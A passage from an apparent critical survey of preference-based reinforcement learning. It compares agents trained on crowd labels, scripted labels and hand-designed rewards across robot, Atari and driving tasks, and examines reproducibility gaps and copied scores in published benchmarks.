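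Online training doesn't use the recordings that make a useless reward look good. On B-Pref's button-pressing task, reversing 30% of the answers made PEBBLE fail most of the time, so the test separated good labels from bad ones. But even online, a constant reward can still guide learning if episodes end early. Hopper's hand-designed reward includes one point for every step the robot stays up, so a robot that learns only to stand still for 1,000 steps collects about 1,000 points. Online training also prevents methods from sharing a label set, because each method produces its own clips.

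Researchers can instead score the reward model without training an agent. Choi and colleagues plotted predicted against hand-designed rewards for clips of the box task. The correlation was higher for ranked lists than for separate pairs, and so was the agent's success rate. Scoring the reward model this way takes the policy algorithm out of the comparison, but a correlation can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose the correct rewards for five clips are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One model predicts 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5, and another predicts 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. Both have a correlation of 0.9 with the correct rewards, but only the second would lead an agent to prefer the fourth clip to the fifth, which is the best.

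Correlation with the hand-designed reward also penalizes annotators who rightly disagree with that reward, for example about a robot that is tipping over. Predicting held-out human answers avoids this problem and needs no hand-designed reward. It is probably the most direct test of whether a reward model has learned what people said. But the held-out clips come from the same recordings as the training clips, so the test can't show whether the model gives sensible rewards to unrecorded behaviour, which an agent may discover as soon as it starts to act.

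## Crowd labels against hand-designed rewards

If people's answers are to replace a hand-designed reward, agents trained on those answers should do about as well as agents trained on the reward. Christiano and colleagues tested this in 2017 on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Their agents learned online, so they couldn't score well by copying recordings of competent behaviour.

### People, a program and the reward itself

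On each task, Christiano and colleagues compared agents that learned from the hand-designed reward, from an error-free scripted teacher and from people. If agents trained on the scripted teacher's answers do worse than those trained on the reward, comparisons convey less than the reward does, even without mistakes. If agents trained on people's answers do worse still, the difference comes from the people or from how the researchers collected their answers.

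People answered 700 queries for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. The researchers removed a penalty for large joint torques from the robots' rewards because annotators can't see torque in a video. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens so that the reward model couldn't rely on it instead of learning what good play looks like.

On the robot tasks, training with 700 scripted answers nearly matched training on the hand-designed reward, and 1,400 answers did slightly better than that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. Human answers were typically a little less effective than scripted ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient depending on the task. They did better than scripted answers on the four-legged robot, where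 annotators were told to prefer an upright posture. The hand-designed reward for that task also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful than the annotators' judgements.

The games were harder. With 3,300 scripted answers, agents matched or came close to the results of training on the game's reward in BeamRider and Pong. They approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Q*bert, and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout. In most games, people's answers worked about as well as the same number of scripted ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted answers. Christiano and colleagues list three possible causes: labelling errors, disagreements between contractors, and an uneven pace of work, which could concentrate the labels in a few stages of training. Better scheduling could fix the uneven pace without any improvement in the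 contractors' judgement.

In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of 1.7 seconds are confusing to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that explores at random rarely manages this, so the game's own reward gives it little guidance at first. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and their agent outperformed the one trained on the game's reward with a similar algorithm.

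Across many tasks, human answers generally work a little less well than scripted ones. But each human result comes from a single run, so the Enduro and Q*bert results could each be partly due to luck.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations to the comparisons. Without access to the games' rewards, its agents beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in seven of nine games and outplayed people in two.

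### How competitive are the Uni-RLHF labels?

Yuan and colleagues trained offline agents on crowd labels and, for comparison, on labels from a scripted teacher. They claim that agents trained on the crowd labels achieved "competitive performance" compared with those trained on well-designed manual rewards.

The table gives average normalised scores for IQL, the algorithm that did best with crowd labels. In each pair, the first score uses a plain network as the reward model and the second uses a transformer. Each label-based score averages three runs per dataset. Imitation means copying every recorded action without any reward. The imitation scores come from *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022), a library of offline algorithms that Yuan and colleagues used for their experiments.

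| Domain | Imitation | Hand-designed reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 50.4 | 81.6 | 73.7 / 69.9 | 73.3 / 69.1 |
| AntMaze | 17.2 | 57.2 | 58.9 / 57.7 | 55.9 / 56.1 |
| Adroit | 52.3 | 59.4 | 53.5 / 55.4 | 49.3 / 54.1 |

The claim holds up best on AntMaze. Imitation scores below 1 in all four of the larger mazes, so copying the recorded behaviour was not enough there. Crowd labels produced about 97% of the improvement over imitation that the hand-designed reward did. Some of that improvement may not come from the labels, because an agent trained on even a useless reward can beat imitation, and Yuan and colleagues did not train one on a constant reward to measure this effect.

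On locomotion, crowd labels lower performance by 8 points with the plain network and 13 with the transformer. Scripted labels lower it by almost as much, so most of the loss comes from replacing a known reward with one learned from comparisons, and very little from people's mistakes.

On Adroit, crowd labels did no better than imitation with the plain network and about two points better with the transformer. Even the hand-designed reward scored only 7 points above imitation, which leaves little room to measure the value of any set of labels.

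The averages hide large differences between datasets, as these IQL scores and their standard deviations show:

| Dataset | Hand-designed reward | Crowd labels, plain network | Crowd labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 67.5 ± 3.8 | 50.8 ± 4.2 | 67.8 ± 4.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 97.4 ± 6.4 | 87.1 ± 6.1 | 22.7 ± 0.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 82.2 ± 3.0 | 67.3 ± 4.8 | 56.5 ± 4.6 |
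| AntMaze, large, "diverse" | 30.3 ± 3.6 | 22.0 ± 11.9 | 29.7 ± 9.4 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | 78.5 ± 8.2 | 57.3 ± 28.9 | 66.1 ± 10.5 |
| Hammer, expert | 128.7 ± 0.3 | 91.2 ± 62.3 | 126.5 ± 2.1 |

The plain network's hammer score probably reflects one failed run, since two runs near 127 and one near 19 would give this average and deviation. This dataset accounts for most of the gap between the two reward models on Adroit.

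With crowd labels, the transformer scored below the hand-designed reward on locomotion almost entirely because of the three medium-replay files, where it averaged 39.6 against 74.7. On the other six files it averaged 83.9 against 85.1. Imitation averages 29 on medium-replay and 61 on the other six, so the transformer's crowd labels look most competitive where copying the recordings already works fairly well. The plain network did better on medium-replay, averaging 64.1, but lost about 7 points on the other files.

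With the other two algorithms, the claim is harder to defend:

| Algorithm and domain | Hand-designed reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, locomotion | 78.3 | 50.9 / 52.1 | 50.1 / 55.7 |
| CQL, AntMaze | 50.7 | 29.3 / 45.6 | 37.1 / 50.1 |
| CQL, Adroit | 2.1 | 42.4 / 41.6 | 40.2 / 42.2 |
| TD3BC, locomotion | 76.5 | 74.8 / 63.3 | 51.9 / 71.8 |
| TD3BC, AntMaze | 19.3 | 28.4 / 21.6 | 23.8 / 25.4 |
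| TD3BC, Adroit | 14.2 | 2.6 / 5.4 | 1.8 / 5.6 |

On locomotion, CQL lost 23 to 28 points with crowd labels, and the plain network scored 50.1, no better than imitation. Scripted labels did about as badly, so the problem is again the learned reward rather than the crowd.

Crowd labels did much worse than scripted ones only with TD3BC. On the medium Walker2d dataset, TD3BC with the plain network scored 86.0 ± 1.5 with scripted labels and 26.3 ± 13.5 with crowd labels. With the transformer, though, crowd labels had the higher locomotion average, by 8 points. Yuan and colleagues argue that scripted labels can be short-sighted, whereas people judge a clip as a whole. If that were the main difference, crowd labels should lead with either reward model, but they lead in six of nine comparisons with the transformer and only one of nine with the plain network. Perhaps only the transformer can learn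 what people notice across a whole clip, as Kim and colleagues' earlier results with expert labels would suggest, but this is a guess, because each score comes from only three runs.

### Errors in the published scores

Yuan and colleagues' scores for hand-designed rewards on the D4RL tasks match those of Tarasov and colleagues almost number for number, including the standard deviations. New runs would not reproduce dozens of results to two decimal places, so Yuan and colleagues almost certainly copied them. They describe all their scores as averages of three runs, but Tarasov and colleagues used four.

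Reusing published scores is a reasonable way to save computing time, but the agents in these comparisons did not train side by side. The copied scores also have an advantage, because Tarasov and colleagues tuned CQL's settings heavily for each domain with the hand-designed reward. Yuan and colleagues kept the library's settings for their learned rewards, though those rewards may have needed different ones. This could explain part of CQL's collapse on locomotion.

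Some of the copied scores are wrong. TD3BC's three Walker2d scores with the hand-designed reward (80.9, 82.2 and 111.7) are IQL's, and should be 82.7, 85.6 and 110.0. The printed average of 76.45 matches the correct values, whereas the printed scores average 76.05. Two of TD3BC's door-opening scores come from a different method, which imitates only the best tenth of the recordings. These mistakes change the averages by less than half a point.

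The scripted-label results contain another error. IQL's listed score with a transformer on Hopper's medium-replay file is 64.42 ± 21.52, identical to TD3BC's result with the hand-designed reward. The printed average implies a score of about 59, so the comparison with crowd labels on that file is unreliable, although the crowd-label score of 22.7 would still be far lower.

CQL's results on Adroit are more misleading. At first sight, crowd labels raised the average from 2.1 to 40 or more, but scripted labels did the same, and those come from the very reward that supposedly failed. Nearly the whole gain comes from the three expert files:

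| Expert file | CQL, hand-designed reward | CQL, crowd labels, plain network | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | −1.4 ± 2.3 | 121.1 ± 12.6 | 109.7 ± 7.3 |
| Door | −0.3 ± 0.0 | 102.6 ± 4.9 | 105.4 ± 0.1 |
| Hammer | 0.3 ± 0.0 | 117.7 ± 4.7 | 126.8 ± 0.6 |

An agent that ignores the reward and copies the expert scores over 100 on all three. CQL scored around zero with the hand-designed reward, so it failed to learn even what imitation would have taught it. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the quality of the crowd's judgement. Tarasov and colleagues warn that CQL is extremely sensitive to its settings, and that settings from another software framework can perform badly on domains such as Adroit. The learned rewards may have suited CQL better because of their scale, since Yuan and colleagues limit the plain network's output to between −1 and 1.

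These three files are also missing from the published list of label sets. Without them, CQL's Adroit average is 3.4 with the hand-designed reward and 3.4 or 6.1 with crowd labels, so the large gain disappears. IQL averages 28.6 with the hand-designed reward and 21.1 or 22.1 with crowd labels, about a quarter lower.

The version Yuan and colleagues published at ICLR 2024 has the same repeated Walker2d scores, the same CQL average of 2.1 and the same driving reward, including its odd term for stopping near the goal.

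### Atari games

Yuan and colleagues trained a version of CQL on five Atari games with each source of reward. They used recordings from the middle of another agent's training because imitation alone would do well on expert recordings. They did not apply the same reasoning to Adroit. The table shows game scores averaged over three runs.

| Game | Hand-designed reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
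|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Crowd labels beat scripted ones in every game, but the advantage is clear only in Breakout. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the differences are well within the variation between runs. The difference in Q*bert is about 2.3 times its standard error, which is only suggestive with three runs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that crowd labels did better because people notice details of play that a simple reward leaves out.

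Even there, the explanation is uncertain. Annotators for Breakout had instructions to prefer the higher-scoring clip, which is also the scripted teacher's rule. The two should differ mainly when neither clip scores, which is common in two seconds of play. People could have a real advantage in those cases, because they can see that a player is about to miss the ball and the scripted teacher compares only the scores. But Christiano and colleagues' agents scored 20 on Breakout with scripted labels, and 50 when given more of them. Those agents trained online with a different algorithm, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a score of 3 looks more like a failure of this experiment than a limit of scripted labels.

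In three games, agents trained on crowd labels did about as well as agents trained on the hand-designed reward, or slightly better. They scored 14 points lower in Boxing and less than half as much in Breakout. The agents trained on the hand-designed reward varied so much in Breakout that even this gap is less than twice its standard error.

### Driving

Driving provides a fairer comparison because Yuan and colleagues scored the agents by success rate rather than by the reward used to train one of them. The three scenarios are cruising on a three-lane road, doing so while other cars cut in, and turning left at a crossing. The agents trained with IQL, again with three runs each.

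| Scenario | Hand-designed reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.03 |
| Cars cutting in | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| Left turn | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The averages for the hand-designed reward and crowd labels are almost the same because two real differences partly cancel. Crowd labels raised success on the left turn by 17 percentage points and lowered it on cruising by 9. Both differences are more than three times their standard error, so the better choice depends on the driving task.

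It is hard to tell how much any of the rewards contributed. For each scenario, Yuan and colleagues recorded 800 drives by an agent that succeeded 40% to 80% of the time and 200 by one that succeeded at least 95% of the time, so between 51% and 84% of all the recorded drives succeeded. Most of the scores in the table fall within that range, so simply imitating the recorded drives might have produced similar scores. The differences between columns still show that the choice of reward mattered, at least for cruising and the left turn.

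Yuan and colleagues describe the crowd-trained agent as more conservative and more faithful to the rules. Their project page shows a left turn in which the agent trained on the hand-designed reward hits the car ahead while the crowd-trained agent waits. This is one chosen example, and they don't report how often each agent collided. The average speeds give mixed support:

| Scenario | Speed with hand-designed reward (m/s) | Speed with crowd labels (m/s) |
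|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 13.65 ± 0.03 | 12.61 ± 0.44 |
| Cars cutting in | 13.84 ± 0.05 | 13.90 ± 0.01 |
| Left turn | 9.75 ± 0.32 | 10.04 ± 0.16 |

The crowd-trained agent drove more slowly only when cruising, where it also failed more often. Comfort, measured by sudden changes in acceleration, hardly differed between the two agents in any scenario.

### Weights or priorities

The annotators did not rely only on their own idea of good driving. Their instructions contained a list of rules in order of priority, written by the team that had designed the reward. The two descriptions of good driving cover much of the same ground:

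| The reward's eight terms | The annotators' rules |
|---|---|
| +20 for reaching the goal | First priority: reaching the end is better than not reaching it |
| −40 for a collision; −6 for leaving the road or a similar mistake | Also first: a car that collides or leaves the road is worse than one that doesn't |
| Distance travelled; −0.3 per time step | Second: the faster car is better, if the difference exceeds 3 m/s (any noticeable difference on the left turn) |
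| +0.3 per time step in the correct lane | Third: the car that keeps to the goal's lane is better (not on the left turn) |
| −1 per lane change | No rule |
| Up to 10 points for ending near the goal | No rule |

They differ mainly in how they combine these considerations. A weighted sum lets one quantity make up for another, but under a priority list no amount of speed makes up for a crash.

Suppose two clips last 50 steps each, each metre travelled earns one point, and both cars stay in the correct lane, so the lane bonus and the time penalty cancel out. Car A covers 50 metres and hits a stopped car on the last step, so it scores 50 − 40 = 10 points. Car B covers 5 metres, waits behind the stopped car and scores 5. A scripted teacher that adds up the rewards ranks Car A's clip higher, while an annotator who follows the list chooses Car B's.

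An agent trained directly on the reward has less reason to make this mistake, because its total reward also depends on what happens after the clip. If a collision ends the drive, the agent loses all the points it could have earned later. But the designers still had to choose a penalty large enough to outweigh the speed gained by risky driving, and the left-turn results suggest that 40 may have been too small.

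The annotators' rules may also explain why the crowd-trained agent cruised more slowly. It was about 1 m/s slower than the other agent, and the rules for cruising don't count speed differences of 3 m/s or less. On the left turn, where nearly any difference in speed counts, the crowd-trained agent was not slower. This explanation is incomplete, because the annotators also used the cruising rules for the scenario with cars cutting in, where the two agents drove equally fast.

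The driving experiment compares two ways for one team to state what it wants. The team can either choose eight weights or write a short list of priorities and pay people to apply it to videos. Agreement with the team's own labels reached 98% on the left turn, so the annotators evidently applied the list much as the team intended.

Yuan and colleagues could have separated the effect of the list from that of the annotators by training an agent on labels from a scripted teacher that follows the list. If that agent had also reached 0.70 on the left turn, the list would explain the improvement, and hiring annotators would have been an expensive way to apply it. If it had stayed near 0.52, the annotators must have noticed something the list leaves out.

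Even if people add no judgement of their own, the experiment may show a practical benefit of crowd labels, because writing such a list could be much easier than choosing weights. Priorities don't require anyone to decide how many metres of travel a collision is worth, and Yuan and colleagues changed their reward several times before they were satisfied with it. But they also revised task descriptions during labelling, and they don't report how long either job took.

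The 2017 experiments have the same issue. Christiano and colleagues told contractors that shooting enemy ships in BeamRider is good and getting shot is very bad, and for three of the eight robot tasks they specified what to look at first and how to break ties. In both studies, untrained people followed goals that researchers had already put into words. A company would use crowd labels in a similar way, but this is different from finding out what people want.

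### Scoring by the reward under test

Except in driving, Yuan and colleagues scored every agent in these comparisons by the environment's own reward, as did Christiano and colleagues. They acknowledge in an appendix that real applications may have no such reward. This scoring also favours the agent trained on the hand-designed reward, because that agent is trained to maximise the same reward used to score it.

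For Walker2d, the annotators were told to prefer a normal walk to an abnormal one, even if the abnormal one gets farther. Suppose one agent lurches forward quickly and gets a normalised score of 85, while another walks steadily and gets 78. The second agent is better by the annotators' rules, but its score is 7 points lower, which makes its training labels look worse.

When crowd labels match the hand-designed reward despite this bias, as they nearly do on AntMaze, the result counts in their favour. When they fall short by 8 points, the agent may have learned the task badly or may have learned what the annotators asked for, and the score doesn't show which. Large failures are easier to interpret. A Hopper score of 22.7 almost certainly reflects bad learning, because annotators weren't instructed to prefer behaviour that scores so low.

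In practice, the two goals seem to have been quite similar. On four locomotion tasks, Yuan and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the hand-designed ones step by step and found a strong correlation. Where the correlation is strong, the scoring bias should be small, but the labels also add little to the existing reward.

Training on the reward that determines the score doesn't guarantee the best score, as Enduro shows. A reward can describe the goal correctly and still be hard to learn from because it comes too rarely or too late. Training on human labels can therefore legitimately score higher, even when the hand-designed reward determines the score, but the comparison is only fair if the baseline works, and CQL failed on Adroit.

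A less biased test would show new judges videos from both agents, without saying which is which, and ask which agent performs the task better. It should also include neutral measures such as falls, collisions and distance. Yuan and colleagues' driving results, which include success, speed and comfort, come closest, but no one compared the final agents blind.

### Goals without a ready-made reward

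Human labels are most useful when nobody has a suitable reward. Christiano and colleagues taught three skills of this kind, giving the labels themselves instead of using contractors. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from 900 queries in less than an hour. HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 queries to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. It did so for a substantial part of the game, but changes in the background disrupted it.

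The Enduro result is especially clear evidence that the labels determined the behaviour. This agent did not learn to overtake, although an earlier one did when trained on the same game by much the same method with different labels.

Yuan and colleagues' two-legged walker learned its front flip from 200 answers. The backflip took more than four times as many, but the robot, the movement and the learning algorithm all differed, so these counts don't show how informative each team's labels were. Yuan and colleagues don't identify their annotators as crowd workers. Both teams offer videos as their main evidence, and neither reports how many attempts succeeded or what a quickly written reward would have achieved. The videos are still fairly convincing, since a robot is unlikely to flip repeatedly by accident.

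In their attribute experiment, they trained one TD3BC agent on the crowd's judgements of several qualities of a robot's walk, then changed the target settings every 200 steps in a 1,000-step run. In one test they set the speed to 0.1, 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0 in turn, and in another they varied the height of the torso. The measured speed and height followed the changes. But a program can measure both, so designers could have written rewards for them.

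Human likeness is a better example of something that only people can judge. In Yuan and colleagues' blind test, all five evaluators picked the intended video as most human-like, which had a 1 in 243 chance of happening if they were guessing. But the test used only one video for each of three settings, so it can't show how reliably the agent responds to the setting in general.

The labelling instructions also make the task easier than it sounds, because they told annotators to rate a robot as less human-like if it fell, shook or stood unsteadily. A low setting may simply have produced an unsteady robot, which the five evaluators could recognize without a subtle sense of how people walk. Comparing several steady walks, including one from an agent trained only for speed and balance, would show whether the robot had learned anything beyond steadiness from the labels.

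## Have shared label sets made methods comparable?

Averages of three runs are weak evidence, but anyone with the same labels can add more runs. If sharing labels works as intended, a second team that trains the same kind of reward model and the same policy algorithm on them should get about the same score. Three other teams have tested new methods on Uni-RLHF's crowd labels, and their papers make it possible to check this.

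### Who uses which labels

Kim and colleagues released the expert labels used for the Preference Transformer in 2023. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, credit this release with helping researchers develop and compare methods. They test their method, SARA, on human labels after adding errors at rates of up to 40%. *PrefMMT* (2024) took its labels for mazes and locomotion from an earlier study, most likely that of Kim and colleagues, and collected new ones for robot-arm tasks. An and colleagues also used human labels for a robot arm in a simulated kitchen.

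Three teams used Uni-RLHF's labels. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced DTR in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. DTR combines a transformer that imitates recordings with a network that estimates the value of each action. *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual reward model with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, and rewards the steps on which that model makes small errors. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, not the Uni-RLHF team) mixes four reward models so that a single model doesn't have to fit annotators with different standards.

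| Label set | Who answered | Tasks | Queries per task | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The researchers | 12 in mazes, locomotion and a robot arm | 100 to 1,000, with 100-step clips | An and colleagues; Luu and colleagues for one file; probably *PrefMMT* and Rajaram and colleagues |
| Uni-RLHF | About 100 crowd workers | 32 according to the project site, 30 in the published list | 2,000 for most, usually with 200-step clips | Tu and colleagues; Pang and colleagues; *PrefMoE* |
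| *PrefMMT* | 10 people | Robot arm | 100 | *PrefMoE*, for five tasks |
| Taranovic and colleagues | 10 people outside the team | 2 with a robot arm | 50 per person | – |

Small private collections are still useful. Taranovic and colleagues trained each of their ten runs on 50 answers from a different person, so the spread between runs includes differences between people.

Even when a team trains on a shared label set, its comparison table may include scores from methods trained on other labels. Tu and colleagues took several competing methods' locomotion scores from earlier papers. On six of the nine files, for example, the DPPO scores come from An and colleagues, who used Kim and colleagues' labels. DTR's reported 7% lead over FTB, the best earlier method in the table, also relies on scores published in another paper. A reader can't tell how much of that lead would remain if both methods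 were trained on the same labels.

### One baseline in three papers

The simplest method in all these papers trains a plain network as the reward model, then runs IQL. Three teams have run this baseline on the crowd labels for Hopper's medium-replay dataset. The table shows their results, along with each team's results using a transformer as the reward model.

| Who ran it | Plain network | Transformer | Runs |
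|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues (Uni-RLHF) | 87.1 ± 6.1 | 22.7 ± 0.8 | 3 |
| Pang and colleagues | 91.7 ± 1.6 | 88.8 ± 2.3 | 5 |
| *PrefMoE* | 27.5 ± 4.5 | 78.6 ± 3.2 | 5 |

The plain network's scores span 64 points. (Tu and colleagues also list 87.1, but they copied that score.) Only the plain-network column repeats the same method, because the transformer in the last row has a different design from the other two. Still, a reader choosing between the two kinds of reward model for this file would conclude from the first paper that the plain network is far better, from the second that the two perform similarly, and from the third that the transformer is far better.

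This file is the worst case among the six locomotion files that all three teams used:

| File | Plain network, Uni-RLHF | Plain network, Pang and colleagues | Plain network, *PrefMoE* | New method, *PrefMoE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 91.0 | 91.5 | 69.9 | 83.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 38.0 | 36.9 | 35.0 | 56.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 109.4 | 109.0 | 96.4 | 108.4 |
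| Walker2d, medium-replay | 67.3 | 69.6 | 68.3 | 79.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 94.3 | 81.7 | 67.0 | 87.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 87.1 | 91.7 | 27.5 | 85.8 |
| Average | 81.2 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 83.5 |

On Walker2d's medium-replay file the three baselines agree to within 3 points. But on average, the new method beats the plain network by 23 points if the comparison uses the PrefMoE team's own baseline, and by only 2 or 3 if it uses either of the others. (The paper gives the new method's average as 84.3, but its six scores average 83.5.)

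In AntMaze, the new method scored 65.1 in the medium maze and 44.8 in the large one, both below the 72.3 and 49.9 that Uni-RLHF had published for the plain network. PrefMoE reports only 6.4 for its own plain network in the large maze, and attributes this to the fact that a model that scores one step at a time can't account for where a path is leading. That can't be the whole explanation, because Uni-RLHF's plain network also scores one step at a time and reached 49.9 with the same labels.

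### What could cause a gap of 60 points?

Because the labels were shared, the annotators can't have caused the differences in results. Random variation between runs is also unlikely to explain the difference between 87.1 and 27.5, which is about 15 times its standard error. It could easily explain the difference between 87.1 and 91.7, which is only 1.3 times its standard error.

Another possible explanation is the choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the agent that a team scores. An agent's performance rises and falls during training, so the best checkpoint usually scores higher than the last. Tu and colleagues report both for DTR. On this file, the last checkpoint scored 92.5 and the best scored 96.0, and the difference was below 4 points on every locomotion file. A less stable algorithm could gain more from picking the best checkpoint, but it is very unlikely to gain 60 points.

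Normalisation (rescaling the predicted rewards before the policy trains on them) can matter more. Tu and colleagues train three reward models, rescale each one's predictions separately, and average them. In a version of DTR without its other refinement, this raised the score on Hopper's medium-replay file from 84.5 to 95.6 but lowered the score on Walker2d's from 79.3 to 65.4. Across nine files, it raised IQL's average by 1 point and TD3BC's by 12. A paper that omits this detail therefore leaves out a choice that can change a single score by more than 10 points.

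The two teams also trained their reward models differently. Tu and colleagues followed Uni-RLHF's advice to train for 100 epochs, or passes through the labels, and stopped early if the model correctly predicted more than 96.8% of its training labels. The PrefMoE team trained for up to 10,000 epochs, held back a tenth of the labels, and kept the version that best predicted those. Using held-out labels this way guards better against memorization, so it would be odd if this difference alone had ruined the baseline.

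The IQL used in PrefMoE may itself have behaved differently. PrefMoE reports that two of its agents, which scored 107.2 and 108.4 on Walker2d's medium-expert file, beat IQL trained on the hand-designed reward. IQL scores 111.7 there in the results that Uni-RLHF copied from Tarasov and colleagues, so PrefMoE's IQL must have done worse even with the correct reward. PrefMoE says only that its IQL settings follow "the original benchmark configurations".

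None of this identifies the cause. The PrefMoE team could have narrowed it down by publishing the rewards each model assigned to the recordings, so that another team could train its own IQL on them. If the score rose to about 90, the problem would be in the policy training, and if it stayed near 27, the problem would be in the reward model.

### When teams share code as well

Pang and colleagues built their experiments on Uni-RLHF's published code, so their results show how closely scores repeat when the labels and most of the software are the same. With the plain network and IQL, eight of the nine locomotion scores were within 5 points of the originals, and the average was 72.7 compared with 73.3.

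Scores for other combinations often did not replicate. For TD3BC with a transformer on Hopper's medium file, Uni-RLHF reported 99.4 ± 0.9, while Pang and colleagues got 22.4 ± 11.0. For IQL with a transformer on medium-replay, Uni-RLHF reported 22.7 and Pang and colleagues got 88.8.

These reruns weaken some results that looked solid in the original paper. On medium Walker2d, replacing the plain network with a transformer had raised TD3BC's score from 26.3 to 84.1. In the rerun, the score rose from 46.0 to 59.4, with standard deviations of 22 and 33, so the transformer may have made no difference. The transformer's poor IQL results on the three medium-replay files also improved, from an average of 39.6 to 62.2.

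Uni-RLHF's three runs on Hopper's medium-replay file varied by less than a point, yet another team's runs averaged 66 points more. The runs behind each score may all have used the same trained reward model. The standard deviation would then include random variation from training the policy but not from training the reward model, and a single bad reward model could have lowered all three scores. Retraining the reward model for every run would show whether this happened.

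Tu and colleagues suggest a different reason for the transformer's trouble. It is trained on 200-step clips but must then score recordings of up to 1,000 steps, which include positions absent from its training. Cutting the recordings into 200-step pieces avoids this, but in a Hopper episode they examined, the predicted reward then rose and fell in a 200-step cycle that had little to do with the robot's movements. Small choices about how to cut the recordings could therefore produce very different scores from the same labels.

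DTR's results replicated much better. Pang and colleagues averaged 81.5 with it on the nine files, compared with the 82.9 its inventors had reported. The largest difference on a single file was 7.6 points.

Rerunning a baseline can also reduce a new method's apparent lead. On the Adroit file of human pen-twirling demonstrations, Uni-RLHF and Pang and colleagues both got about 57 with the plain network and IQL, but Tu and colleagues got 99.8. Across six Adroit files, Tu and colleagues' average for this baseline was 38.1, compared with 21.1 in the original paper. Their new method, DTR, averaged 49.1, which is 11 points above their rerun baseline but 28 above the published one.

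### Tuning against the live environment

Researchers usually choose an offline algorithm's settings by testing the resulting agents in the live environment. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a stricter evaluation method and short, readable implementations of offline algorithms.

Suppose a team tries 20 settings for its new method and one for the baseline. Every setting has a true score of 70, and each measured score has a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 20 measurements will be about 79 on average, so the team will probably report a lead of about 9 points although the methods are equally good. Fresh runs with the chosen setting would remove this error. If some settings really are better, though, the advantage survives fresh runs, and readers may credit the method for a gain that came from a more thorough search.

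*Unifloral*, the code that accompanies the paper, includes an evaluation that shows how much search a method needs. In its example, a program picks eight trained policies at random and tests them in the environment for up to 200 trials. After each trial, it chooses which policy to test next, favouring those that look promising or have had few tests. It also records how well the policy that looks best so far performs. Repeating this 1,000 times gives an average score for each number of trials. The scores can show, for example, that one method does well after five trials while another needs 100.

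For methods that learn from human feedback, live tuning also uses the reward that the labels were meant to replace. The live score on Hopper is the hand-designed reward summed over as many as 1,000 steps, so 200 trials could draw on up to 200,000 individual rewards, compared with 2,000 human answers in the label set. An engineer who turned to human feedback because no good reward existed couldn't tune this way.

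Tu and colleagues publish their settings for DTR, which differ between files. For example, the maximum weight on the estimated value of actions is 3 for Hopper's medium-replay file and 1 for its other two. They show training curves for several values and chose among them partly by how well the agents performed. The locomotion baselines they copied from Uni-RLHF were not tuned this way, because Yuan and colleagues had kept the settings from an existing library. Taranovic and colleagues used the same settings for all their robot-arm tasks, but reported each agent's peak performance, after averaging over eight neighbouring tests to reduce noise. They did this for every method, which is fairer, although a method with erratic performance still gains more from it.

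Researchers could tune with human answers instead. A team with eight candidate agents could show people videos of all 28 pairs and collect ten answers for each. At ten seconds per answer, this would take about 47 minutes. The 280 answers should count towards the method's labelling budget.

### What a fixed label set can test

The case for fixed label sets still holds despite these problems, which even support part of it. If each team had hired its own annotators, researchers could have attributed the gap between 87.1 and 27.5 to the annotators. Because the teams used the same labels, the gap points to software and training choices, which researchers can investigate without paying for new labels. Fixed labels also let researchers add errors in controlled amounts. The PrefMoE team reversed the same share of human answers for every method, just as B-Pref's users can with answers from scripted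 teachers.

The main objection to shared label sets is that they fix the questions as well as the answers. This limits tests of query selection, and an agent that learns online can't get human feedback on new behavior it has just tried.

Pang and colleagues ran a test that shows why this matters. They took reward models trained on the fixed data and used them to train agents online, with no further answers. The table gives the agents' total reward under the hand-designed function:

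| Data behind the learned reward | Plain network | Conditional diffusion model | Hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 241 ± 178 | 2,297 ± 629 | 1,316 ± 210 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | −1,025 ± 699 | 2,517 ± 1,623 | 1,819 ± 1,012 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | −6 ± 0.5 | 1,038 ± 230 | 1,927 ± 450 |

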